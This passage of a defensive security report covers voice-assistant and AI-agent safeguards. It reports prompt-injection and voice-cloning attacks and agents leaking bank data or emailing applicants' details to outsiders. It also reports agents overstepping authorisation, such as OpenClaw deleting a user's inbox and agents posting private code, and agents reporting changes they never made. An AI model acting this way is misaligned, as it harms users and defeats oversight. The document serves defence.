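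### When the voice is the credential

Speaker verification uses a person's voice in place of a password. The owner first records some speech, and the software turns it into a numerical description of the voice. It does the same with each new request and measures how similar the two descriptions are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software accepts the speaker.

Even when accurate, voice matching shows only who spoke. It may also reject an owner with a cold if its threshold is strict, or accept the owner's sibling if its threshold is loose.

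Replay is a more basic problem because a recording of the owner contains the owner's real voice, so a more accurate voice comparison may accept it more readily. Voice cloning can also produce sentences the owner never said. In the tabletop attack described earlier, Liu and colleagues used cloned voices to get past the voice checks on phones.

Liveness checks are meant to verify that a person is speaking at that moment. Some analyze the audio for traces left by a loudspeaker or speech synthesis. Others require the speaker to repeat an unpredictable phrase, which defeats a recording made in advance but may not stop software that can generate the phrase in a cloned voice within seconds.

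The ASVspoof challenges are public competitions for systems that detect fake speech. In ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, the best detector trained only on the organisers' data had an equal error rate of about 8.6%, and the best detector that could also use outside data reached about 2.6%. At 2.6%, a detector would reject about 26 of every 1,000 genuine recordings and accept about 26 of every 1,000 fake ones. Both voice cloning and detection have changed since then.

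Attackers can do better than an average fake by trying several cloning tools and keeping the ones that work, and they can repeat an attempt that fails. Suppose a clone passes the voice match 90% of the time and the fake-speech detector misses it 5% of the time. If the two checks are independent, one attempt succeeds 4.5% of the time. Ten independent attempts give the attacker a 37% chance of at least one success, compared with 13% for three. Limiting the number of attempts therefore helps almost as much as a considerable improvement in the detector.

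Amazon accepts voice as a credential for some privileged actions. According to Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, a skill that unlocks or disarms a car remotely must require either a minimum level of authentication confidence or a PIN managed by the carmaker. Developers can choose the level of checking for other requests.

Owners can also restrict shopping to recognised voices, but according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, the restriction does not cover Amazon Pay transactions or digital purchases, such as Kindle books, audiobooks and Prime videos. A guest whose voice Alexa does not recognise might therefore still be able to buy a film.

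Voice matching is more useful for limiting what strangers can do than for approving an expensive action. In Google's home assistant, for example, a household manager can restrict searches of the home's camera history to people whose voices match. A false match could still expose private information, but the restriction makes searching harder for a stranger.

### PINs and unlocked phones

A spoken PIN is useful evidence because it is unlikely to come up in ordinary conversation. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so three random guesses have a 0.03% chance of success. People who choose 1234 or a birth year lose much of that protection.

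Amazon launched its software for connected locks in February 2017 without voice unlocking, and said it would wait for additional security, according to VentureBeat. It added the feature the following year, with the opt-in and spoken PIN described earlier. Turning the feature on requires re-entering the Amazon account's email address and password, according to Consumer Reports, so a person shouting through a window cannot enable it.

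PINs protect well against televisions and guests, but less well against an attacker who has been listening, because the owner has to say the PIN aloud each time. A visitor can overhear it, and a hidden device can record it. The recording may contain both the owner's voice and the correct PIN, in which case adding a voice match would not stop a replay.

Saying a PIN also approves whatever action the system has chosen, even if the user doesn't know what it is. If someone says "lock the front door" and the assistant asks for a PIN to unlock it, the unexpected request is a useful warning. But if someone wants to unlock the back door and the assistant selects the front door, they expect the request and will probably say the PIN. A malicious skill could also ask for the PIN under a pretext.

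Companies use PINs differently even within one product. Amazon's example message for disarming a home alarm includes the PIN, so the alarm company's software can check it. The unlock message described earlier has no PIN, so the lock has to rely on Alexa's decision.

Apple requires users to unlock their device before Siri can unlock a door, although they can ask Siri to lock the door remotely, according to Apple's *Control your home with Siri*. For a HomePod speaker, the owner has to authenticate on an iPhone or iPad with a face, fingerprint or passcode, as iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication* explains. When Apple introduced this safeguard, the HomePod could not distinguish between voices.

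This is a form of out-of-band confirmation, because the approval does not travel through the smart speaker's microphone. A television or a cloned voice cannot supply the owner's fingerprint. The protection is weaker if the phone is already unlocked when the request arrives, because that shows only that somebody authenticated recently, not that the same person asked to open the door. The phone in a user's hand may also pick up a bystander's voice.

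Google's rules for voice unlocking are less clear. *Integrating with Google Home*, by the lock maker Yale, describes an assistant that asks for a spoken PIN. Another lock maker, Nuki, tells customers that they currently cannot lock or unlock doors by voice because of Google's switch to Gemini and a limitation involving PINs. Yale is most likely describing the older Google Assistant.

In Google's app, some locks require a passcode for remote unlocking. According to Google, owners can save the code on one phone and then unlock the door with a single tap. This is more convenient, but it makes the door's security depend on the phone's.

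The table gives the published rules for the main systems.

| Company | Privileged action | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Unlocking a door | Off until the owner enables it; spoken PIN each time |
| Amazon | Disarming an alarm | Owner must enable it; example message includes a PIN |
| Amazon | Unlocking a car | Minimum authentication confidence, or the carmaker's PIN |
| Amazon | Buying something | Optional voice code or recognised-voice limit; owners can also turn purchasing off |
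| Apple | Unlocking a door through Siri | User must unlock the device first |
| Apple | Unlocking a door through a HomePod | Authentication on an iPhone or iPad |
| Google | Unlocking a door by voice | PIN in Yale's instructions; unavailable with Gemini, according to Nuki |
| Google | Unlocking a door in the app | Passcode for some locks; owner can save it for one-tap use |

Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* and *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* describe the purchase controls. An optional code is reasonable for small orders that the customer can cancel, but it leaves the choice to people who may never open the settings.

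Rules based on the type of device can also leave gaps. In SafeBreach's demonstrations, a yes was enough to open a connected window. An open ground-floor window may be as useful to a burglar as an open door, so the protection should depend on the consequences of the action and not only on whether the device is a lock.

### Approval on a screen

An approval screen can show exactly what will happen, for example "Send $50 to Maria Lopez from joint account". A user who asked to send $15 can see the mistake and refuse. The user can also take more time than a spoken question allows, which is especially useful for checking long names, addresses and account numbers.

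The user has to approve a displayed request on the screen itself, through a tap, fingerprint or passcode. Otherwise, a spoken answer to another question can still count as consent. In one version of Yair's attack, the real question was on the phone's screen, but the user was listening and answered aloud.

The screen should also take its text from the pending tool call. If the language model writes the description, a hostile message may change both the description and the action. Software outside the model can take the recipient, amount and account from the call, show them in the user's language and reject any later change unless the user approves again.

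Requiring approval on the owner's phone screen would have stopped the message to the wrong recipient in Portland. Either person could have caught the mistake by looking at the screen, and if neither had approved the message, it would not have been sent. It would also stop a hidden audio command that can control a speaker but not the owner's phone. None of the benchmarks above tested such a screen, so there is no comparable figure for how many mistakes people would catch.

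A screen that accurately describes an action cannot correct a user's false reason for approving it. SafeBreach also showed that a hostile notification could make Gemini report a message that a trusted contact had never sent, such as a manager's request to upload documents. A user who believes the message may check that the destination on the screen matches the one in the message, then approve the upload the attacker wanted.

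A driver should not read a payment screen while driving, and some users cannot see one. A system could hold the payment until the car is parked, or read the details aloud through a trusted device and ask for a fingerprint. Accepting any spoken yes instead would remove most of the protection the screen provides.

### Approving out of habit

People who see the same request many times may stop reading it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. The prompts were for actions such as running commands on a computer, so the figure may not apply to payments or door locks.

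The 93% approval rate does not show how many harmful actions people approved. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and ten of those requests are dangerous. A user who approves 93% refuses 70, which might include all ten dangerous requests or none. To measure habituation, researchers would need to insert known mistakes among ordinary prompts and track what share of them people catch as the number of prompts grows.

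Still, an approval rate that high is a good reason to be wary of adding more prompts. If nearly every request is harmless, people may get used to pressing yes without reading, which makes the prompts less useful. A designer can make dangerous requests stand out by letting an agent play music or search for flights without asking, and by showing a distinct screen only for actions such as payments.

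Inconvenient security checks can also lead people to avoid them. In *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025), a HomePod owner complains about having to unlock an iPhone every time they ask Siri to open the garage, and asks for a workaround. Users in the Google forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* wanted voice control back, and one had returned to the older assistant on a phone and watch.

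These are only a few complaints, but they point to a design problem. An owner who creates an automation to get around the phone check may leave the garage less secure than a spoken PIN would have. The check should be quick enough that people keep it, but not so easy that they can complete it without noticing.

The table rates each design on its own, assuming it works as intended. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not measured success rates.

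| Design | Mishearing | Bystander | Crafted audio | Misled user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken yes | Weak: the system can mishear the answer too | Weak: background speech can supply the yes | Weak: an attacker can play the yes | Weak: the user may have heard a different question |
| Read-back and spoken yes | Partial: agents may ignore the correction | Weak: someone else can still answer | Weak: an attacker can still play the yes | Partial: helps if the user hears the real action |
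| Voice match | None: the right voice can accompany the wrong words | Partial: helps with strangers, but not the owner's side talk | Weak to partial: depends on detecting replay and cloning | None: the user's voice is genuine |
| Spoken PIN | Partial: an unexpected request is a warning, but a wrong value can pass | Strong, unless the bystander knows the PIN | Partial: fails if the attacker has recorded or learned the PIN | Weak: the user may give the PIN for the wrong action |
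| Unlocked phone | None: it does not check the request | Strong while locked, weak once unlocked | Strong while locked, weak once unlocked | None: the user has already unlocked it |
| Tap or fingerprint on a screen showing the exact action | Strong if the user reads it | Strong if only the owner can approve | Strong if the audio cannot control the screen | Partial: reveals a hidden action, but not a false reason for it |

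## Limiting what a matched request can do

A screen that shows the exact payment protects the owner only if the owner reads it. Other designs do not rely on anyone's attention. Their designers assume the system will sometimes match a request wrongly, so they limit the damage a wrong match can do.

The main idea is least privilege, which means giving a program only the privileges its job needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It limits the damage from accidents and errors as well as attacks, all of which a voice assistant faces.

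The rule is harder to apply when software has to guess what the job is. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version in which the agent commits to the tools a task requires and other software disables the rest. If the owner asks for music, the agent has no access to the lock. But if the matcher mistakes a line of television dialogue for a request to unlock the door, that becomes the task, and the agent gets access to the lock. A limit that protects against wrong matches has to depend on something the match cannot change, such as whether the request came through an open microphone.

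### Sorting actions by harm

A designer can first ask whether the owner could undo a mistaken action, and what might happen before they do. The owner can relock a door with one tap, but a burglar may already be inside. In *EqualAI CEO* (2026), Miriam Vogel similarly distinguishes a mistaken purchase, which may be refundable, from an intimate disclosure, which nobody can take back.

The table applies this to a home assistant with five actions. The numbers are invented and continue the earlier example of an always-listening agent that matches other people's talk to some action 365 times a year, including about seven matches to privileged actions.

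| Action | Can the owner undo it? | What the open microphone can do | Wrong matches a year | Average cost of each without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | Yes, at once | Play anything | 300 | $0.05 |
| Set the heating | Yes, apart from the wasted energy | Choose from 16 to 23°C | 58 | $0.50 |
| Order from a shop | Usually, for a limited time | Add to the basket | 4 | $40 |
| Send a message | No | Save a draft | 2 | $50 |
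| Unlock the front door | Not what happens while it is open | Nothing | 1 | $1,000 |

Without limits, these mistakes cost $1,304 a year. The last three actions account for seven of the 365 wrong matches but 97% of the cost. Halving every error rate would save $652. Preventing the open microphone from triggering those three actions would save $1,260 even if matching didn't improve, provided nobody later approves a wrong order or message by hand.

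The figure for the door is the least certain because it averages many uneventful mistakes with a rare burglary. Even if a wrongly unlocked door cost only $50 on average, the last three actions would still make up 88% of the total.

Baskets and drafts keep much of the convenience. The owner can build a shopping list while cooking, then place the order on a phone.

The limits have to apply to arguments as well as tools. Google uses one command for both locking and unlocking, so a rule that allows only locking has to check the command's argument. The heating limit would block the mishearing that turned 22 into 32. It would not block a mishearing of 22 as 20, but that error does little harm.

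Harmless actions can also combine into harmful ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that can only search for files and move them. A hostile instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. Similarly, if a homeowner has set up an automation that unlocks the door when a certain playlist starts, playing music belongs in the same group as unlocking the door.

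Searching and acting also need separate permissions, even when they feel like one task. Vogel recounts a *Forbes* report about Jason Yeh, an investor who asked the AI assistant Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee. An assistant with permission only to search would have had to stop after listing restaurants.

### Limiting what the model can read

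Least privilege also applies to information. A bank's voice agent needs confirmation that a caller's security answer is right or wrong, but it does not need access to the answer on file.

Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, tested how much this matters by building voice agents for a bank's call centre, an IT help desk and a logistics dispatcher, using seven audio models. In one version, the agent could read customer records directly, while in the other it could only query an intermediate layer and use the results.

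An automated attacker based on GPT-4o then talked to the agents. It played roles such as an impatient customer or somebody claiming to work for the company, and changed tactics based on the agents' answers. It made ten attempts for each combination of five roles and five kinds of attack, for a total of 250 conversations per model, each up to ten turns long.

Two of the attacks were attempts to get past identity checks or extract private information. In privilege escalation, the attacker sought powers the caller should not have, such as a higher credit limit. Data poisoning planted false instructions or records for the agent to act on later. Resource abuse wasted the agent's time, for example with irrelevant questions.

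| Attack | Direct access: average success (highest) | Query-only access: average success (highest) | Models that did better with query-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 13.5% (18.0%) | 0% (0%) | 7 of 7 |
| Privacy leakage | 19.1% (27.8%) | 0% (0%) | 7 of 7 |
| Privilege escalation | 14.5% (27.8%) | 8.5% (14.8%) | 7 of 7 |
| Data poisoning | 10.1% (18.8%) | 10.9% (15.2%) | 2 of 7 |
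| Resource abuse | 56.3% (71.8%) | 57.4% (71.2%) | 4 of 7 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives 20.8% as the highest rate of authentication bypass, but the table has 18.0%.

The zeros make sense because an agent cannot reveal a record it cannot read, however persuasive the request. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist persuasion better, but this protection depends on limiting the agent's access, so it should carry over to other models.

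Query-only access did not remove the bank agent's tools for requesting a credit increase or creating a transfer. The rules for the agent's behaviour were in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The prompt also included an instruction never to refuse to help customers, which may have made the agent easier to persuade.

The success rate of data poisoning rose by 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points for five of the seven models. This is weak evidence that query-only access made poisoning worse, since the researchers tested each model on only 50 conversations of each kind, and 3.6 points is fewer than two conversations. Some published rates, such as 14.8%, do not correspond to a whole number of conversations out of 50, so the researchers may have averaged more runs than they describe. A language model judged success from transcripts by whether the agent complied, so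 an attack could count as successful if the agent falsely claimed to have raised a credit limit.

### Separating instructions from data

An agent that reads messages may find instructions in them. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that plans the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the request "send today's schedule to my boss" to illustrate this kind of design, which works as follows:

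1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the calendar. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to the boss.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the calendar entries in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, which has no tools, formats the entries.
4. Before each tool call, the software can check security rules against a record of where every value came from.

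Suppose a hostile calendar invitation contains an instruction to email the schedule to a stranger. The second model may follow the instruction, but it can only produce text, and the program has no step that emails a stranger. A security rule can also stop private data from reaching anyone who has no right to see it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary sandboxing. A sandbox that permits email may let through a plausible message containing stolen data because it does not track where the data came from.

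Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs of this kind. In all of them, software or the system's structure enforces the limit, so the limit holds even if hostile text fools a model.

| Design | What the system enforces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can pick the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading outside data | Hostile data can change values, such as the text of an email |
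| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can get itself misclassified |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside data only by a variable's name | The data itself can be false |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | A program fixes the possible steps in advance | Hostile data can change values |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's words before the model handles the results | The user's words have already shaped the query |

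A traditional voice assistant is close to an action selector, because it chooses from a fixed list of actions that the text of a web page cannot add to. Instructions hidden in a page are therefore no threat, but the assistant can still match a request to the wrong action and, for example, unlock a door.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegated work to four others. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. A planner has to write its program before seeing any data, and stronger models seem to do this better.

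On a separate test with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from two older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-4.1 followed 36.1% of the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.6%, while Fable 5 followed 1.5% and GPT-5.5 none. On these attacks, a developer using GPT-5.5 would have given up usefulness without gaining any security. But the attacks came from an existing benchmark, and attackers who adapt to a model have beaten every leading model in large-scale tests, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge.

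The few attacks that still succeeded did so when one agent passed work to another. In one demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, a database contained a hostile instruction among job applicants' details. The first agents treated the text as data, but the coordinating agent then included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing instructions and data separately between agents stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

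CaMeL and the design patterns do not stop a wrong request that arrives through the user's own channel, because they treat the user's request as trusted. In a voice assistant, that request is usually whatever the recogniser transcribed. If it transcribes television dialogue as "unlock the front door", the planning model writes a one-line program to unlock the door, and the software runs it as written. A cloned voice, a guest's command or a misheard name can lead to the same result.

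Separation helps more with recordings that the user gives the assistant to process. A designer could send a meeting recording to a model without tools, which would limit an attack such as AudioHijack. The designer cannot do the same with sound from the room, because the owner's real requests also arrive that way.

Even rules that limit the type of action an agent can take don't block an attack that needs the same type of action as the user's real task. This was the case in most of the 14 problem cases that *Bounded Agents* (2026) analyses. For example, if the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, permission to make payments also lets it pay the wrong payee.

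### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told the AI agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" on her email, but it started deleting her inbox. She said she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, as quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

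The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue's real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, shortening earlier text to make room, and her instruction to wait for approval disappeared. She called trusting the agent with her real inbox a "rookie mistake".

Her limit was a sentence in the agent's working text, which also had to hold thousands of emails. If the mail account had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, the limit would have held no matter how much text the agent processed or lost.

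Agents also overstep when their instructions are still available to them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user authorised. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent posted the user's sensitive code there, then reported the correct fix.

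The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so only the user's words limited the agent. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

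Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can be expected to overstep in one of every five tasks a user delegates. That rate is too high for ordinary use, because they built the tasks around past failures and included pressures that might lead an agent to overstep. But they counted only the violations they had specified in advance, so the rate would exclude any others.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressures and 17.6% of the time when somebody had planted hostile instructions. A filter for attacks would miss the ordinary cases. The agents also didn't reliably avoid forbidden actions that were harmful. They took such actions 17.9% of the time, compared with 20.8% for forbidden actions without direct harm, a difference that could be due to chance.

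Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, so the result does not prove that requiring them to ask would have the same effect. The simulated user always answered and never approved a forbidden action, which a busy person can't be relied on to do.

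Written limits can still help. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave the programming agent Claude Code tasks with and without a sentence stating what it was allowed to do. It overstepped 17.1% of the time without the sentence and never with it. They think the agent was reacting to the sentence itself and no longer working out the boundaries of the task. If so, its good behaviour depends on users stating limits they would normally take for granted. *SNARE* (2026) found that agents overstepped in 19.51% of harmless programming tasks.

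Written rules also fail when the model lacks the facts to apply them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke an organisation's policy in 286 of 300 risky cases. Adding general rules to the prompt reduced this to 122, but the models still lacked some facts about the people or items involved.

An enforced rule can look those facts up. *NOMOS* (Yu, 2026) presents a program that turns a written company policy into automatic checks on tool calls. A language model can help write the checks, but they run without one. In simulated airline customer service, the share of changes to the company's data that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

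Turning a policy into working rules is the difficult part. Yu's program had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. Some of these rules blocked the tool needed to meet their own requirements, and others depended on information that the tool call did not contain. A system enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one, so developers have to test the rules before relying on them.

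The most important rules for a home assistant can be much simpler. For example, the software that controls a lock can refuse every unlock request that comes through the open microphone, without having to judge anyone's intentions.

### Caps, delays, undo and logs

Some mistakes will pass every rule, particularly those that look like ordinary use. Further controls can limit how much they cost.

A spending cap should cover a period as well as a single purchase. If the only limit is $40 per order, an attacker who can repeat a request 100 times can spend $4,000. A cap of $50 a week limits the weekly loss to that amount, however many requests get through. The bank or shop should enforce the cap, because an agent may lose the instruction that sets its budget, just as Yue's agent lost its instruction.

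The total loss still depends on how soon somebody notices. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents, compiled by the security firm Manifold. The median incident took 70 days to be discovered, and security controls detected only 11. At $50 a week, an unnoticed problem could cost about $500 in 70 days. People would probably notice an unexpected parcel sooner than a small subscription.

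Delaying a matched request gives the owner time to cancel it. This works well for changes that are rarely urgent, such as adding a payee or changing a delivery address. The system could hold the change for a day and notify the owner by phone. A delay would not work for unlocking a front door while a visitor waits outside.

The owner also needs a way to cancel that does not depend on the agent. Yue could see what was going wrong but could not stop it from her phone. A button that withdraws the agent's access to the mail account would work even if the agent ignored every message.

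A system can undo an action only if it has kept the earlier state. It needs a record of the previous temperature, such as 19 degrees, to reverse a change to the heating, and a copy of an email to restore it. If the mail service empties its bin after 30 days, an owner who discovers a deletion after 70 days cannot recover the email.

The software should treat every undo command as a new action and apply the permission rule for that action. Undoing "lock the front door" unlocks it, so an open microphone that is only allowed to lock the door must not be able to undo the locking.

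Logs show which actions to undo, and a useful entry would contain the transcript, the matched action and its arguments, the score, the approval and the device's reply. The lock cannot keep this record alone because it never receives the score. The agent's own account is not enough either, since agents sometimes report changes they never made. The software that carries out the action should keep the record, and the agent should not be able to edit it. In a simulated crisis that Vogel's organisation ran for executives, the records lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what an agent had done.

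Logs can also expose a household's private conversations, especially if they include false activations. Keeping full details only for privileged actions would reduce this risk, and those are the actions an owner is most likely to need to investigate.

There is little evidence on how well any of these measures work in homes. Wang and colleagues say that containing and reversing an agent's actions are unsolved problems for audio agents.

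### The cost in convenience

People buy an assistant to do things without reaching for a phone. If it can only fill a shopping basket or save a draft, they still have to finish the task themselves. Vogel writes that help from an agent can be transformative for people with demanding jobs, caring duties or a disability. These people may also find an extra step hardest.

Strict designs can make agents less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared several defences on the same benchmark. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, so it may not show CaMeL at its best.

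Other enforced limits reduce task completion much less. With *Kairos* (2026), a system that checks actions outside the model, an agent completed 51.7% of ordinary open-ended tasks, compared with 53.3% without protection. Attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%. The gap in task completion was larger during attacks, when the protected agent completed 37.1% of users' tasks and the unprotected one 55.5%. Losing some work during an attack is a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that can spend money.

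Checks can also make an agent more useful by stopping mistakes before they take effect. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% when software inspected each proposed change to an airline's database before allowing it. The paper treats this result as suggestive because nobody has repeated the experiment.

The action groups also preserve most everyday convenience. Music and heating work as before, and the owner can grant narrow exceptions for things that matter, such as reordering the same coffee for up to $20 a month. Under that exception, a mistaken match could spend up to $20 on unwanted coffee.

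The objection is strongest for somebody who cannot get to the door or use a phone, because a ban on voice unlocking removes one of their best reasons to own the system. They could give approval by pressing a button on a wristband instead of speaking. If that is impractical, the owner could allow voice unlocking only from 9:00 to 9:15, when a carer arrives. The door would then be vulnerable to a wrong match only during those 15 minutes.
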